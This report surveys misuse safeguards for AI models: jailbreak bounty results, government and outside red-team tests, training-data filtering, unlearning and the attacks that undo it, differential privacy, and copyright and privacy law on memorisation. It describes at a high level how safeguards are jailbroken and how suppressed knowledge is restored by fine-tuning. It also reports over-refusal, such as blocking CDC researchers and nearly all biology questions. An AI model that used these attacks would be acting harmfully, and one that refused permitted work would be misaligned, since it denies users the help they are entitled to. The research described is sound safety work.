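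| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Live traffic refused | Computing cost (older version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The production version needs little compute because a probe checks every exchange and passes only about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing it. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions in the required detail. Anthropic's original 2025 system increased compute by 23% and refused 0.38% of live traffic.

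The evidence that the newer version costs less is stronger than the evidence that it resists jailbreaks better. At the older version's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and would turn up one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The versions also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and the bounty during the series. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, a month after the paper, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

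A safeguard with a low average failure rate can also have a failure that anyone can repeat. If only one attack prompt in 10,000 works, but it works every time, the company measures a failure rate of 0.01% even though anyone with a copy of that prompt can reliably get past the safeguard. The hours needed to find an attack and the number of questions it gets the model to answer are therefore more informative than the average failure rate.

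An attack that gets past classifiers can also make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other. They warn that the difference between the two suggests attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

### Why results date quickly

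The AI Security Institute publishes the best-known government measurements of safeguards. According to UKTN (2025), the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), written from inside the institute, reports that for some models the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

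Davies reports that it took 5 hours to get help with biological misuse, but 10 minutes to get other harmful content. More capable models weren't much harder to jailbreak, since capability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The UK's AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort and money each company puts into its defences, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

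OpenAI's own figures changed even faster. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) called that family's safeguards "our most robust yet". Two months later, OpenAI published these refusal rates for a fixed set of attack prompts:

| Subject of the attack prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
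| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI used attacker models to write prompts that would break earlier GPT models. The test also ran without the public service's classifiers, so a user of GPT-5.6 Sol would have found it harder to get these answers than the table suggests. Still, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so earlier exposure to the same attacks doesn't fully explain Astra's gain.

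An attacker built to break Astra could make it look weak too. Newer models can also do worse. In the same test, GPT-5.5 Thinking refused 11.5% of the high-risk biology prompts, while the later GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. A six-month-old test might therefore overstate a service's danger if the company has since fixed the flaw, or understate it if someone has since found a new one.

### Why a developer's own test needs an outside check

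When a company tests its own safeguards, it chooses the questions, the attackers and the definition of success. Even an honest company can overlook the same problem in both the safeguard and the test.

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe biology requests and 97.0% of dual-use ones, which could serve either good or harmful ends. SecureBio tested Astra with safeguards in place and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. OpenAI's figures cover the model's responses without those extra safeguards, so SecureBio's figure should have been higher if the requests and scoring had been the same. The gap probably comes from different requests and a different view of what counts as safe. Astra didn't necessarily give dangerous help with the other 17.1%, because SecureBio noted in its review of the previous model that answers other than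 refusals can vary a lot in risk.

OpenAI also gave four private companies more access than ordinary users have, including feedback on which layer had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require the model to remain useful for the dangerous task after it is jailbroken. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with cyberattacks, and the company says it added protections in response. The four companies' results are good evidence that serious flaws are hard to find, but they don't show that none exist.

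Outsiders sometimes find weaknesses that a developer missed. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, researchers at Amazon found a technique that got past its safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities, according to DIGIT. Anthropic restricted access to the model and later restored access. It also pointed out that other models could find the same vulnerabilities, which is more relevant to uplift than to whether the safeguards worked. GAO's investigators were also outsiders, but OpenAI itself replayed their requests on Astra.

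Testers should examine the same service that users get, with every layer of safeguards in place. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) warns that a tester can otherwise credit a newly added safeguard with a block that came from the model provider. Outside checks are also more useful if they include harmless requests, since a service that refused everything would pass a test made up only of dangerous ones.

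### What over-refusal costs

Over-refusal means refusing or blocking a request that the service should have answered. Anthropic's production classifiers refused only 0.05% of exchanges in live traffic, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. But that average includes everyday requests, such as help with an email or some code. The rate can be far higher for biologists, whose legitimate questions are closer to hazardous topics. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* tested safeguards for biology assistants twice, with a limit of 20% on the share of harmless requests blocked. It couldn't rule out rates as high as 51.8% in one test and 40.9% in the other.

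Claude also blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026). The same article describes how Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so safeguards can be too strict for some users and too weak against others.

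According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, accepting that it would refuse many harmless ones. It did so because misuse could be catastrophic and its classifiers couldn't yet separate dangerous requests from harmless ones precisely enough. Waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. As a safety margin, Anthropic also deliberately blocked questions that were very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones.

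Hazardous requests are hard to identify partly because the same laboratory work can help or harm people. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. One of the three false alarms from the classifier in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* was a protein from tick saliva that researchers use to study blood clotting.

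When a question is blocked on Fable 5, the system passes it to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. This makes Anthropic's extra blocking easier to defend when it affects a student with a homework question than when it affects a researcher who needs the stronger model. The company's case also depends on how much harm the extra blocking prevents, which nobody has measured. Meanwhile, it hinders some people trying to prevent or treat disease.

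In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Users can now ask about lab results and symptoms, but the system still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. The drop in fallbacks doesn't prove that the classifier has become more accurate, because a classifier that missed more harmful content could also trigger fewer of them. Anthropic says it checked whether the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use content, but it didn't include a miss rate in its announcement.

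In cybersecurity, too, some of the improvement comes from a change in the rules. Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 block 60% fewer harmless requests than before, partly because it now lets users search for software vulnerabilities.

Astra's results suggest that strengthening a model's defences can still make it refuse more harmless requests. OpenAI's overview says Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones. In OpenAI's biology tests, however, the share of harmless requests refused rose from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.2% for Astra. SecureBio measured a rise from 1% to 4.7%.

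### The case for verified access

A classifier has to treat a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker the same way if they send the same words, but information about the user can distinguish them. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that safe access to hazardous content will require checks on accounts and institutions, and enough stored data to detect misuse.

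Account verification can give defenders access to help that a model's standard safeguards mostly block. For example, security teams write demonstration attacks to check whether a flaw in their own software is real. Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's test requests for such demonstrations under its standard safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the settings for verified defenders. In a separate test that included work outside the programme's purpose, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests under Daybreak Blue.

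Access for biologists is developing more slowly. OpenAI runs a programme for organisations it has vetted, and Anthropic has introduced one that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards on some Claude models. Anthropic says most researchers in biology and chemistry have to use its Opus models until its separate programme with the US government opens more widely. Verification takes time and paperwork, so a small laboratory or a researcher outside the United States may find it harder to qualify than a large American institution.

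An identity check doesn't show what a user intends to do. The users in Anthropic's five biology cases were all working scientists, so checking their qualifications alone would not have excluded them. Checking their institutions might have stopped the chikungunya project, which was for a military research institute. OpenAI still monitors its verified users and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help for them.

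Account checks are harder to apply when a company builds a product on a hosted model, because many users may share the company's account. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each user's requests, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the rest. These measures require the developer to control the service, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that monitoring, filtering and account bans become unenforceable once anyone can download the model's weights.

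## Can the content be removed from the model itself?

Developers can keep much hazardous content out of a model by filtering its training data, but nobody has found a reliable way to remove it from a finished model. By one estimate, someone with a filtered model's weights and suitable text could undo the effect of the filtering through further training, using less than $100 of computing.

### What refusal training leaves behind

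Refusal training can hide knowledge without removing it, so a jailbreak or fine-tuning can bring it back. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, cites the argument that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain intact.

Developers can target the knowledge itself by keeping hazardous or sensitive text out of the training data, or by trying unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model.

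### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. Their full process has four steps:

1. **Flag.** A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on relevant biology. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to need a second look.
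2. **Review.** A small classifier reads the flagged documents and estimates how likely each is to contain unwanted content.
3. **Remove.** The program discards documents that score above a threshold and replaces them with others.
4. **Train.** The model learns from what is left.

The review used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In the main training phase, the researchers skipped the review and discarded every flagged document, about 8.4% of the total. They used the classifier for only one version of the model, in the shorter final phase.

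The models had 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the WMDP biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. To fix this, they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple choice, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but kept some ability. They scored no lower than the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

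The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. This is a large improvement, but O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs about $50.

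That price applies only if the attacker already has good text to train on. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and a collection of actually dangerous text might be harder to assemble. Filtering may therefore protect a model mainly by forcing an attacker to find the data and expertise. Nobody has measured how much of either an attack needs.

Filtering training data seems to work better on facts than on attitudes. Models that never saw toxic text have sometimes been easier to push into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be rude or compliant without precise knowledge, whereas a scientific fact may come from only a few documents.

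### Filtering by AI companies

An experiment at Anthropic had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a medium-sized model on the rest. Its score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Because guessing would get 25%, the filter removed about a third of the model's lead over chance:

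(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 33%

The unfiltered model scored barely above chance, so the experiment provides little evidence about models with a lot of hazardous knowledge. Scores in unrelated subjects didn't fall significantly. The team did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

The researchers found that a classifier can do well on test documents and still filter training data poorly. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of six methods at sorting machine-written test documents, but when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one trained with no filter. They suggest that the test documents were too unlike real ones.

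According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI says it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the training data for an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, complained in the same article that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about this stage of training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data but leaves filters for specific harms to future work.

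### Does filtering work on larger models?

In the main follow-up experiments in 2026, researchers trained several sizes of the same model, so the results show how the effect changes with size. These models were all smaller than O'Brien's, so the experiments don't replicate the result at a larger scale.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, from models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered individual tokens from the training data, so they could remove a medical sentence and keep the rest of the document. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

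Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters. The filtered subjects included virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. As models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind on these subjects but stayed close on everything else. The simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens for fine-tuning, so the evidence on resistance to attack is much weaker than the evidence on scale.

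Maiwald and colleagues tested protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting them, and the effect was greater in larger models. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. This cost $47 to $79 for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, and less for smaller ones. The cost of undoing a filter may therefore rise with model size but still be trivial.

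### Mislabelled text and removable parts

A stricter filter misses less of the target text but discards more useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien's biology classifier caught 98% of the target documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets.

Shilov's team tried an alternative that keeps the hazardous text in training but confines what the model learns from it. The developers reserve some weights for the hazardous subject. Only those weights change when the model trains on text labelled hazardous, and the developers set them to zero after training. Unlabelled text on the same subject also tends to change mainly the reserved weights, so a labelling mistake does less damage.

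Roland and colleagues built a similar system with a removable module for each subject. When they labelled only half of the data, the model without its modules did as well on the removed subjects as a normal model 60% of the way through training. With ordinary filtering, the model did as well as a normal one 85% of the way through. A company could switch a module on for verified users and off for everyone else, which would normally require training two models. It could also delete the module before releasing the weights publicly. Neither team has tested its system on a model of commercial size.

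### How unlearning works

Ordinary training lowers a model's prediction error on all of its text. The simplest kind of unlearning continues to do so for text the developer wants to keep, but raises the error on text the model should forget:

unlearning loss = error on text to keep − λ × error on text to forget

Training minimizes this total, and λ sets how much forgetting counts toward it. If λ is too high, the model also gets worse at related subjects, because they use many of the same weights as the content being removed.

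Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method researchers often use for comparison, changes the model's internal state instead of its predictions. It pushes the numbers inside the network towards a random target when the model processes hazardous text, and penalises any change to them when the model processes other text. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, similarly disrupts how the model processes hazardous text.

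To see whether unlearning has worked, testers first check that the model scores lower on the hazardous subject and about the same on others. But a low score could mean the knowledge is hidden rather than gone. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a better test, which divides the facts into two groups, A and B. The developer makes the model unlearn both, then the tester fine-tunes it on group A and asks about group B. If the model recovers the facts in B, and they can't be inferred from the facts in A, it must still have held them. The paper cites recovery rates above 88% for leading unlearning methods.

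A tester can often restore forgotten knowledge without using any material on that subject. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had suppressed. Storing the weights at lower precision, a routine way to make a model smaller, can also bring knowledge back, according to *KUDA* (2026). *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods on the WMDP biology material and found that none could prevent relearning once the attacker had tried enough settings.

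### Why the knowledge comes back

The survey concludes that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, much as refusal training does. After some methods, the model appears to have forgotten, but a small change to its weights in almost any direction reverses the effect. Fine-tuning on a handful of examples can be enough.

Newer methods try to make that point less fragile. They look for weights w that keep the unlearning loss U low even after the most damaging small change d:

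minimise over w: the largest U(w + d), for any d no bigger than r

This protects the model only against changes up to the size r that the developer planned for, and an attacker can exceed r by continuing to train.

Unlearning still has some advantages over filtering. A developer can apply it without training a new model, and circuit breaking beat filtering on O'Brien's multiple-choice questions. Combining the two made the models harder to attack than either did alone. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while it didn't increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

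How much longer filtering lasts than RMU depends on the filter. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing a document filter took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing the best token filter took 13 times as many. Shilov and colleagues needed 13 million tokens to undo RMU in a small model that had learned biology from Wikipedia, and 85 to 92 million to undo filtering.

### Suppressing knowledge during training

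The most favourable recent result comes from moving unlearning into the original training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents, then used some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting medical text. The table gives the number of tokens of medical papers that an attacker needed to make each model as good at predicting such papers as an unfiltered one:

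| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

At the larger size, the attack took about 20 times as long with suppression as with filtering alone. Suppression had little effect on general text but did somewhat more harm to biology, because biology overlaps with medicine. Its benefit grew quickly with size, while RMU hardly improved.

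The 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of those used to train the model, and an attacker could process them with very little compute. The figure isn't comparable with O'Brien's 305 million, because predicting the text of medical papers is a different task from answering questions about hazardous biology. Some of what an attacker regains so quickly may be the papers' style rather than their facts. When the attack ended, the suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than the filtered ones, though no worse than those with token filtering.

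### Deduplication and differential privacy

A topic filter is less useful for private text, because someone's phone number can appear in a document on any topic. Developers can search for personal details and delete them, as Beam's developers did. They can also remove duplicate and near-duplicate passages, since a model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated in its training data. Deduplication lowers the risk but doesn't put a limit on it, because a model might still memorise a number that appears once, and the software might miss duplicates that are worded differently.

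Differential privacy does set a limit. It is a mathematical guarantee that one piece of training data can have only a small influence on the finished model. Take any two training sets that differ in a single sequence of text. For every possible outcome of training:

P(outcome with the sequence) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

The same must hold with the two training sets swapped. Epsilon (ε) limits how many times more likely an outcome can become when the sequence is included, so a smaller ε means more privacy. Delta (δ) is an extra allowance that should be close to zero. To meet the guarantee, the training procedure caps how far each sequence can move the weights at every step, then adds random noise to hide its remaining influence.

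Google used this method throughout the training of VaultGemma, an open-weight model with 1 billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (2025) gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, for sequences of 1,024 tokens. Suppose Marta's phone number appears in one sequence, and a model trained without that sequence would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the number in some test. Since e² is about 7.4, including the sequence can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million.

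The protection weakens quickly with repetition, because each copy counts as a separate sequence. VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times. With seven copies, the effective ε is 14, and e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, so the worst-case guarantee would no longer rule out the model reciting the number. Nor would it do so for a number that dozens of directories have copied. In practice, however, Google prompted the model with about a million passages from its training data and detected no memorisation, exact or approximate, though every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had shown some.

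The cost in quality is high:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, no differential privacy | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google compares the result to a model from about five years earlier that lacked such protection. Gemma 3 also benefits from a newer design and training recipe, so privacy protection may not account for the whole gap.

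Developers can instead apply differential privacy only while fine-tuning, for example on a hospital's records. This protects the records, but not anything the model memorised before fine-tuning. It also makes the model less accurate. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.2 1B sorted news stories by topic with 90.1% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning and 77.1% with differential privacy at an ε of 8. On a harder test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 48.3%, where chance is about 33%. Tightening ε from 8 to 3 lowered accuracy by only about two more points on each test, so most of the loss came from using differential privacy at all.

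Differential privacy does not prevent a model from learning hazardous knowledge. It lets the model learn whatever many documents have in common, including a dangerous procedure described in dozens of papers.

### Once anyone can download the weights

The filters and account checks of a hosted service don't protect an open-weight model, and its users can fine-tune away its refusals. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's summary of its own research, argues that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only where people use a model through a service the developer monitors. A developer who discovers a problem in an open-weight model can publish a safer version but can't recall the copies people already have.

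Keeping hazardous content out of the weights before release therefore matters far more for these models than for hosted ones. What other developers release also matters. If one company filters its model and another publishes an equally capable one without filtering, an attacker can choose the second.

Releasing weights still has substantial benefits, among which O'Brien and colleagues list transparency, open research and a wider distribution of power. Training a large model costs more than most universities can afford, so outside researchers depend on published weights to find and fix its flaws. This is why much of the evidence on memorisation comes from Llama, Pythia and OLMo. A hospital can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, without sending patients' records to an AI company. O'Brien's team released its own models so that others could study the safeguards, but withheld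 the hazardous text it had filtered out.

### When the model can look it up

Removing knowledge from the weights doesn't stop a model from using the same knowledge when it appears in the context window. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, apparently by disrupting how the model read the passage, but every defence failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

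An agent with a search tool could find such passages by itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool, so the model would add little. This is convincing for a fact that is easy to find and understand, but less so for an agent that reads fifty papers and works out which ones matter.

The experiment doesn't show how well a filtered model would do that harder job, because the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. A model that has never learned the subject might not know what to search for or notice when two papers contradict each other. To find out, testers would have to give filtered and unfiltered agents the same search tools and a long, harmless research task in the subject that was filtered out.

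## Who is legally responsible for what a model reproduces?

Legal responsibility depends on the content and the country. A German court has held OpenAI responsible for song lyrics that its models memorised and reproduced, while US courts haven't yet decided whether a model can itself be an unlawful copy. European privacy law gives people rights over their personal data, but those rights are hard to apply to a model's weights. Laws on dangerous instructions mostly require large developers to plan for severe risks and report serious incidents.

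### Song lyrics in a German court

GEMA, a German society that represents composers, songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* reports that on 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that both the memorisation of the lyrics in the models and their reproduction in the chatbot's answers infringed copyright. According to a summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, the court treated the weights of GPT-4 and GPT-4o as copies even if they hold the lyrics only as probability values.

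The court held that the EU exception allowing some copying for text and data mining covers temporary analysis but not a lasting copy inside a model. It also held OpenAI, rather than the users who asked for them, responsible for the infringing answers because OpenAI designs and trains the models.

Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court acknowledged that training data is hard to remove from a finished model but still required OpenAI to prevent further infringements. An output filter could keep the lyrics from users, but by the court's reasoning, the copy in the weights would remain.

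OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the case appears to still be before the Munich Higher Regional Court. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the court misunderstood the technology, because models don't store copies that anyone can simply call up. This is true in that the weights contain no file of lyrics, but the legal dispute is about whether the ability to produce the lyrics is enough to count as a copy. The EU's highest court could eventually settle the question, though the Munich judges saw no need to refer it there. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that they pointed to a Hungarian case already pending before that court, C-250/25.

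In July 2026 the same Munich chamber ruled mostly for GEMA against Suno, which runs a music generator. Only the songs' music was in dispute, not their lyrics. GEMA had entered each song's title, style and original lyrics, but nothing about its melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno argued that these targeted prompts made the user responsible. The court still found copies in the training, the model and the outputs, according to DATEV's *Urteil-GEMA-gegen-SUNO*.

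An English court reached the opposite result about weights in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), holding that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's pictures.

### Fair use in the United States

Most US cases depend on fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges consider why someone used the work, what kind of work it is, how much of it they copied and whether the copying hurts the work's sales or licensing.

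In June 2025, two California judges ruled at least partly for AI companies that had trained models on books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because thirteen authors had offered no meaningful evidence that its models would harm the market for their books. He warned that training on copyrighted works without permission would often be illegal.

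According to an analysis on Mondaq (2026), both judges noted that there was no evidence the models could produce substantially similar text that would substitute for the authors' books. Neither ruling therefore decides how the law treats a model that does repeat a book. Ahmed and colleagues later extracted most of a Harry Potter novel from Claude, which is closer to that kind of evidence, although they needed a jailbreak to do it.

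Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before fees. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest copyright settlement by an AI company. According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), the settlement covers only conduct up to 25 August 2025 and not what the AI produces, so authors can still sue over Claude's answers.

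In September 2026 a federal appeals court held that ROSS Intelligence, an AI developer, had no fair-use right to train a legal search tool on 2,243 case summaries from Westlaw, a competing service. But the court distinguished the case from those about generative models because the tool could not generate new text.

Anthropic also disputes responsibility for infringing answers, arguing in a suit over song lyrics that users cause any lyrics to appear in Claude's outputs, as PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports. This resembles the argument that failed in Munich. The California judge heard both sides on 21 October 2026 without ruling, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence*. Another judgment, on 4 November, dismissed music publishers' claims against Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs,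 but *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the publishers may amend their complaint.

### The New York Times case

Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan is handling about a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft together, including those by the *New York Times* and the Authors Guild. In October 2025 he let authors' claims about ChatGPT's answers go ahead (Smith, *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim*). In September 2026 the *Times*, OpenAI and Microsoft each asked him to rule in their favour without a trial. The Justice Department supported OpenAI (Axios, *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, 2026). By 11 November Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders but had not decided the fair-use question (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026).

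The *Times* argues that the California rulings don't apply, because the authors in those cases didn't show that the models' outputs competed with their work. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT almost never repeats news articles. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives these figures:

| Test | Result reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 20 million conversations with users | 24 verbatim copies (0.00012%) |
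| More than 68,000 outputs about 710 randomly chosen works | no copies |
| More than 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 works | 2.3% of the text on average |
| The publishers' own tests, with more than 250 million prompts | partial copies of less than 2.6% of works, averaging under 4.4% of each |

These figures come from OpenAI, and the publishers dispute its case. The first row is a share of all conversations, most of which presumably had nothing to do with news. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 copies. The count also excludes close paraphrases. But the copies seem to be short. The longest that OpenAI cites from the publishers' analyses of conversations are 29 and 43 words.

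It also matters whether the conversations took place before or after OpenAI introduced a filter to block copies of protected books and articles. In March 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over 88 million outputs from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Conversations recorded with the filter on show what users received, but not what the model would have produced without it. A low rate of copying is better evidence that ChatGPT doesn't replace a newspaper subscription than that the weights contain no articles.

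The case also covers web pages that ChatGPT fetches while answering, so this part of the dispute would remain even if OpenAI removed every article from the model's weights. OpenAI argues that extracting facts from a page is fair use and that the publishers gave implied permission. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports that the publishers deny both claims in a brief of 23 October.

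### When a model counts as a copy

No US court has yet decided whether a model contains a copy of a work it memorised. Some courts have rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically an adaptation of everything it was trained on. Lemley and Cooper find little guidance on this question in the statute or earlier cases, and predict that courts will look at what a model does. Under this approach, a model would contain a copy of a book only if someone could easily extract the book from it.

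They consider this the most likely outcome under current law but unsatisfying as policy, and suggest changing the law. One difficulty with such a test is that the same weights can be easy or hard to extract text from, depending on who is trying. Someone who downloads Llama 3.1 70B can use beam search to recover most of a Harry Potter novel, while a customer of a filtered chatbot built on the same model might get none of it. A company could also make its model stop counting as a copy by strengthening the refusals, without removing any text from the weights, and a newly discovered jailbreak could make the model count as a copy again.

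Lemley discloses that he has represented defendants in several of the cases the article discusses, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, and says he had no clients as of July 2026. Under the prediction, some models would count as copies, so it doesn't simply favour those defendants.

Whether a model's weights count as a copy of protected work affects what a court could order. The owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley sued Anthropic in October 2026 and asked the court to have unauthorised copies destroyed, including any in model weights. Fox Rothschild's *All Shook Up* (2026) calls an order that covers the weights "a remarkable remedy". If a court found that an open-weight model's weights are a copy, anyone who distributes them could also face liability.

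### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. Marta's phone number is clearly personal data when a chatbot displays it, but it is harder to say whether the number is personal data while it is still in the model's weights.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data-protection authority argued that language models store no personal data, so people's data rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, disagreed that December, saying in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To treat a model as anonymous, its developer must show that the chance of someone extracting personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Regulators judge this case by case, considering every extraction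 method that someone is reasonably likely to use.

This test also depends on extraction, but it is stricter than the one Lemley and Cooper expect for copyright. A phone number that appears only after thousands of attempts might not be straightforward to extract, but the chance of extracting it could still be more than insignificant.

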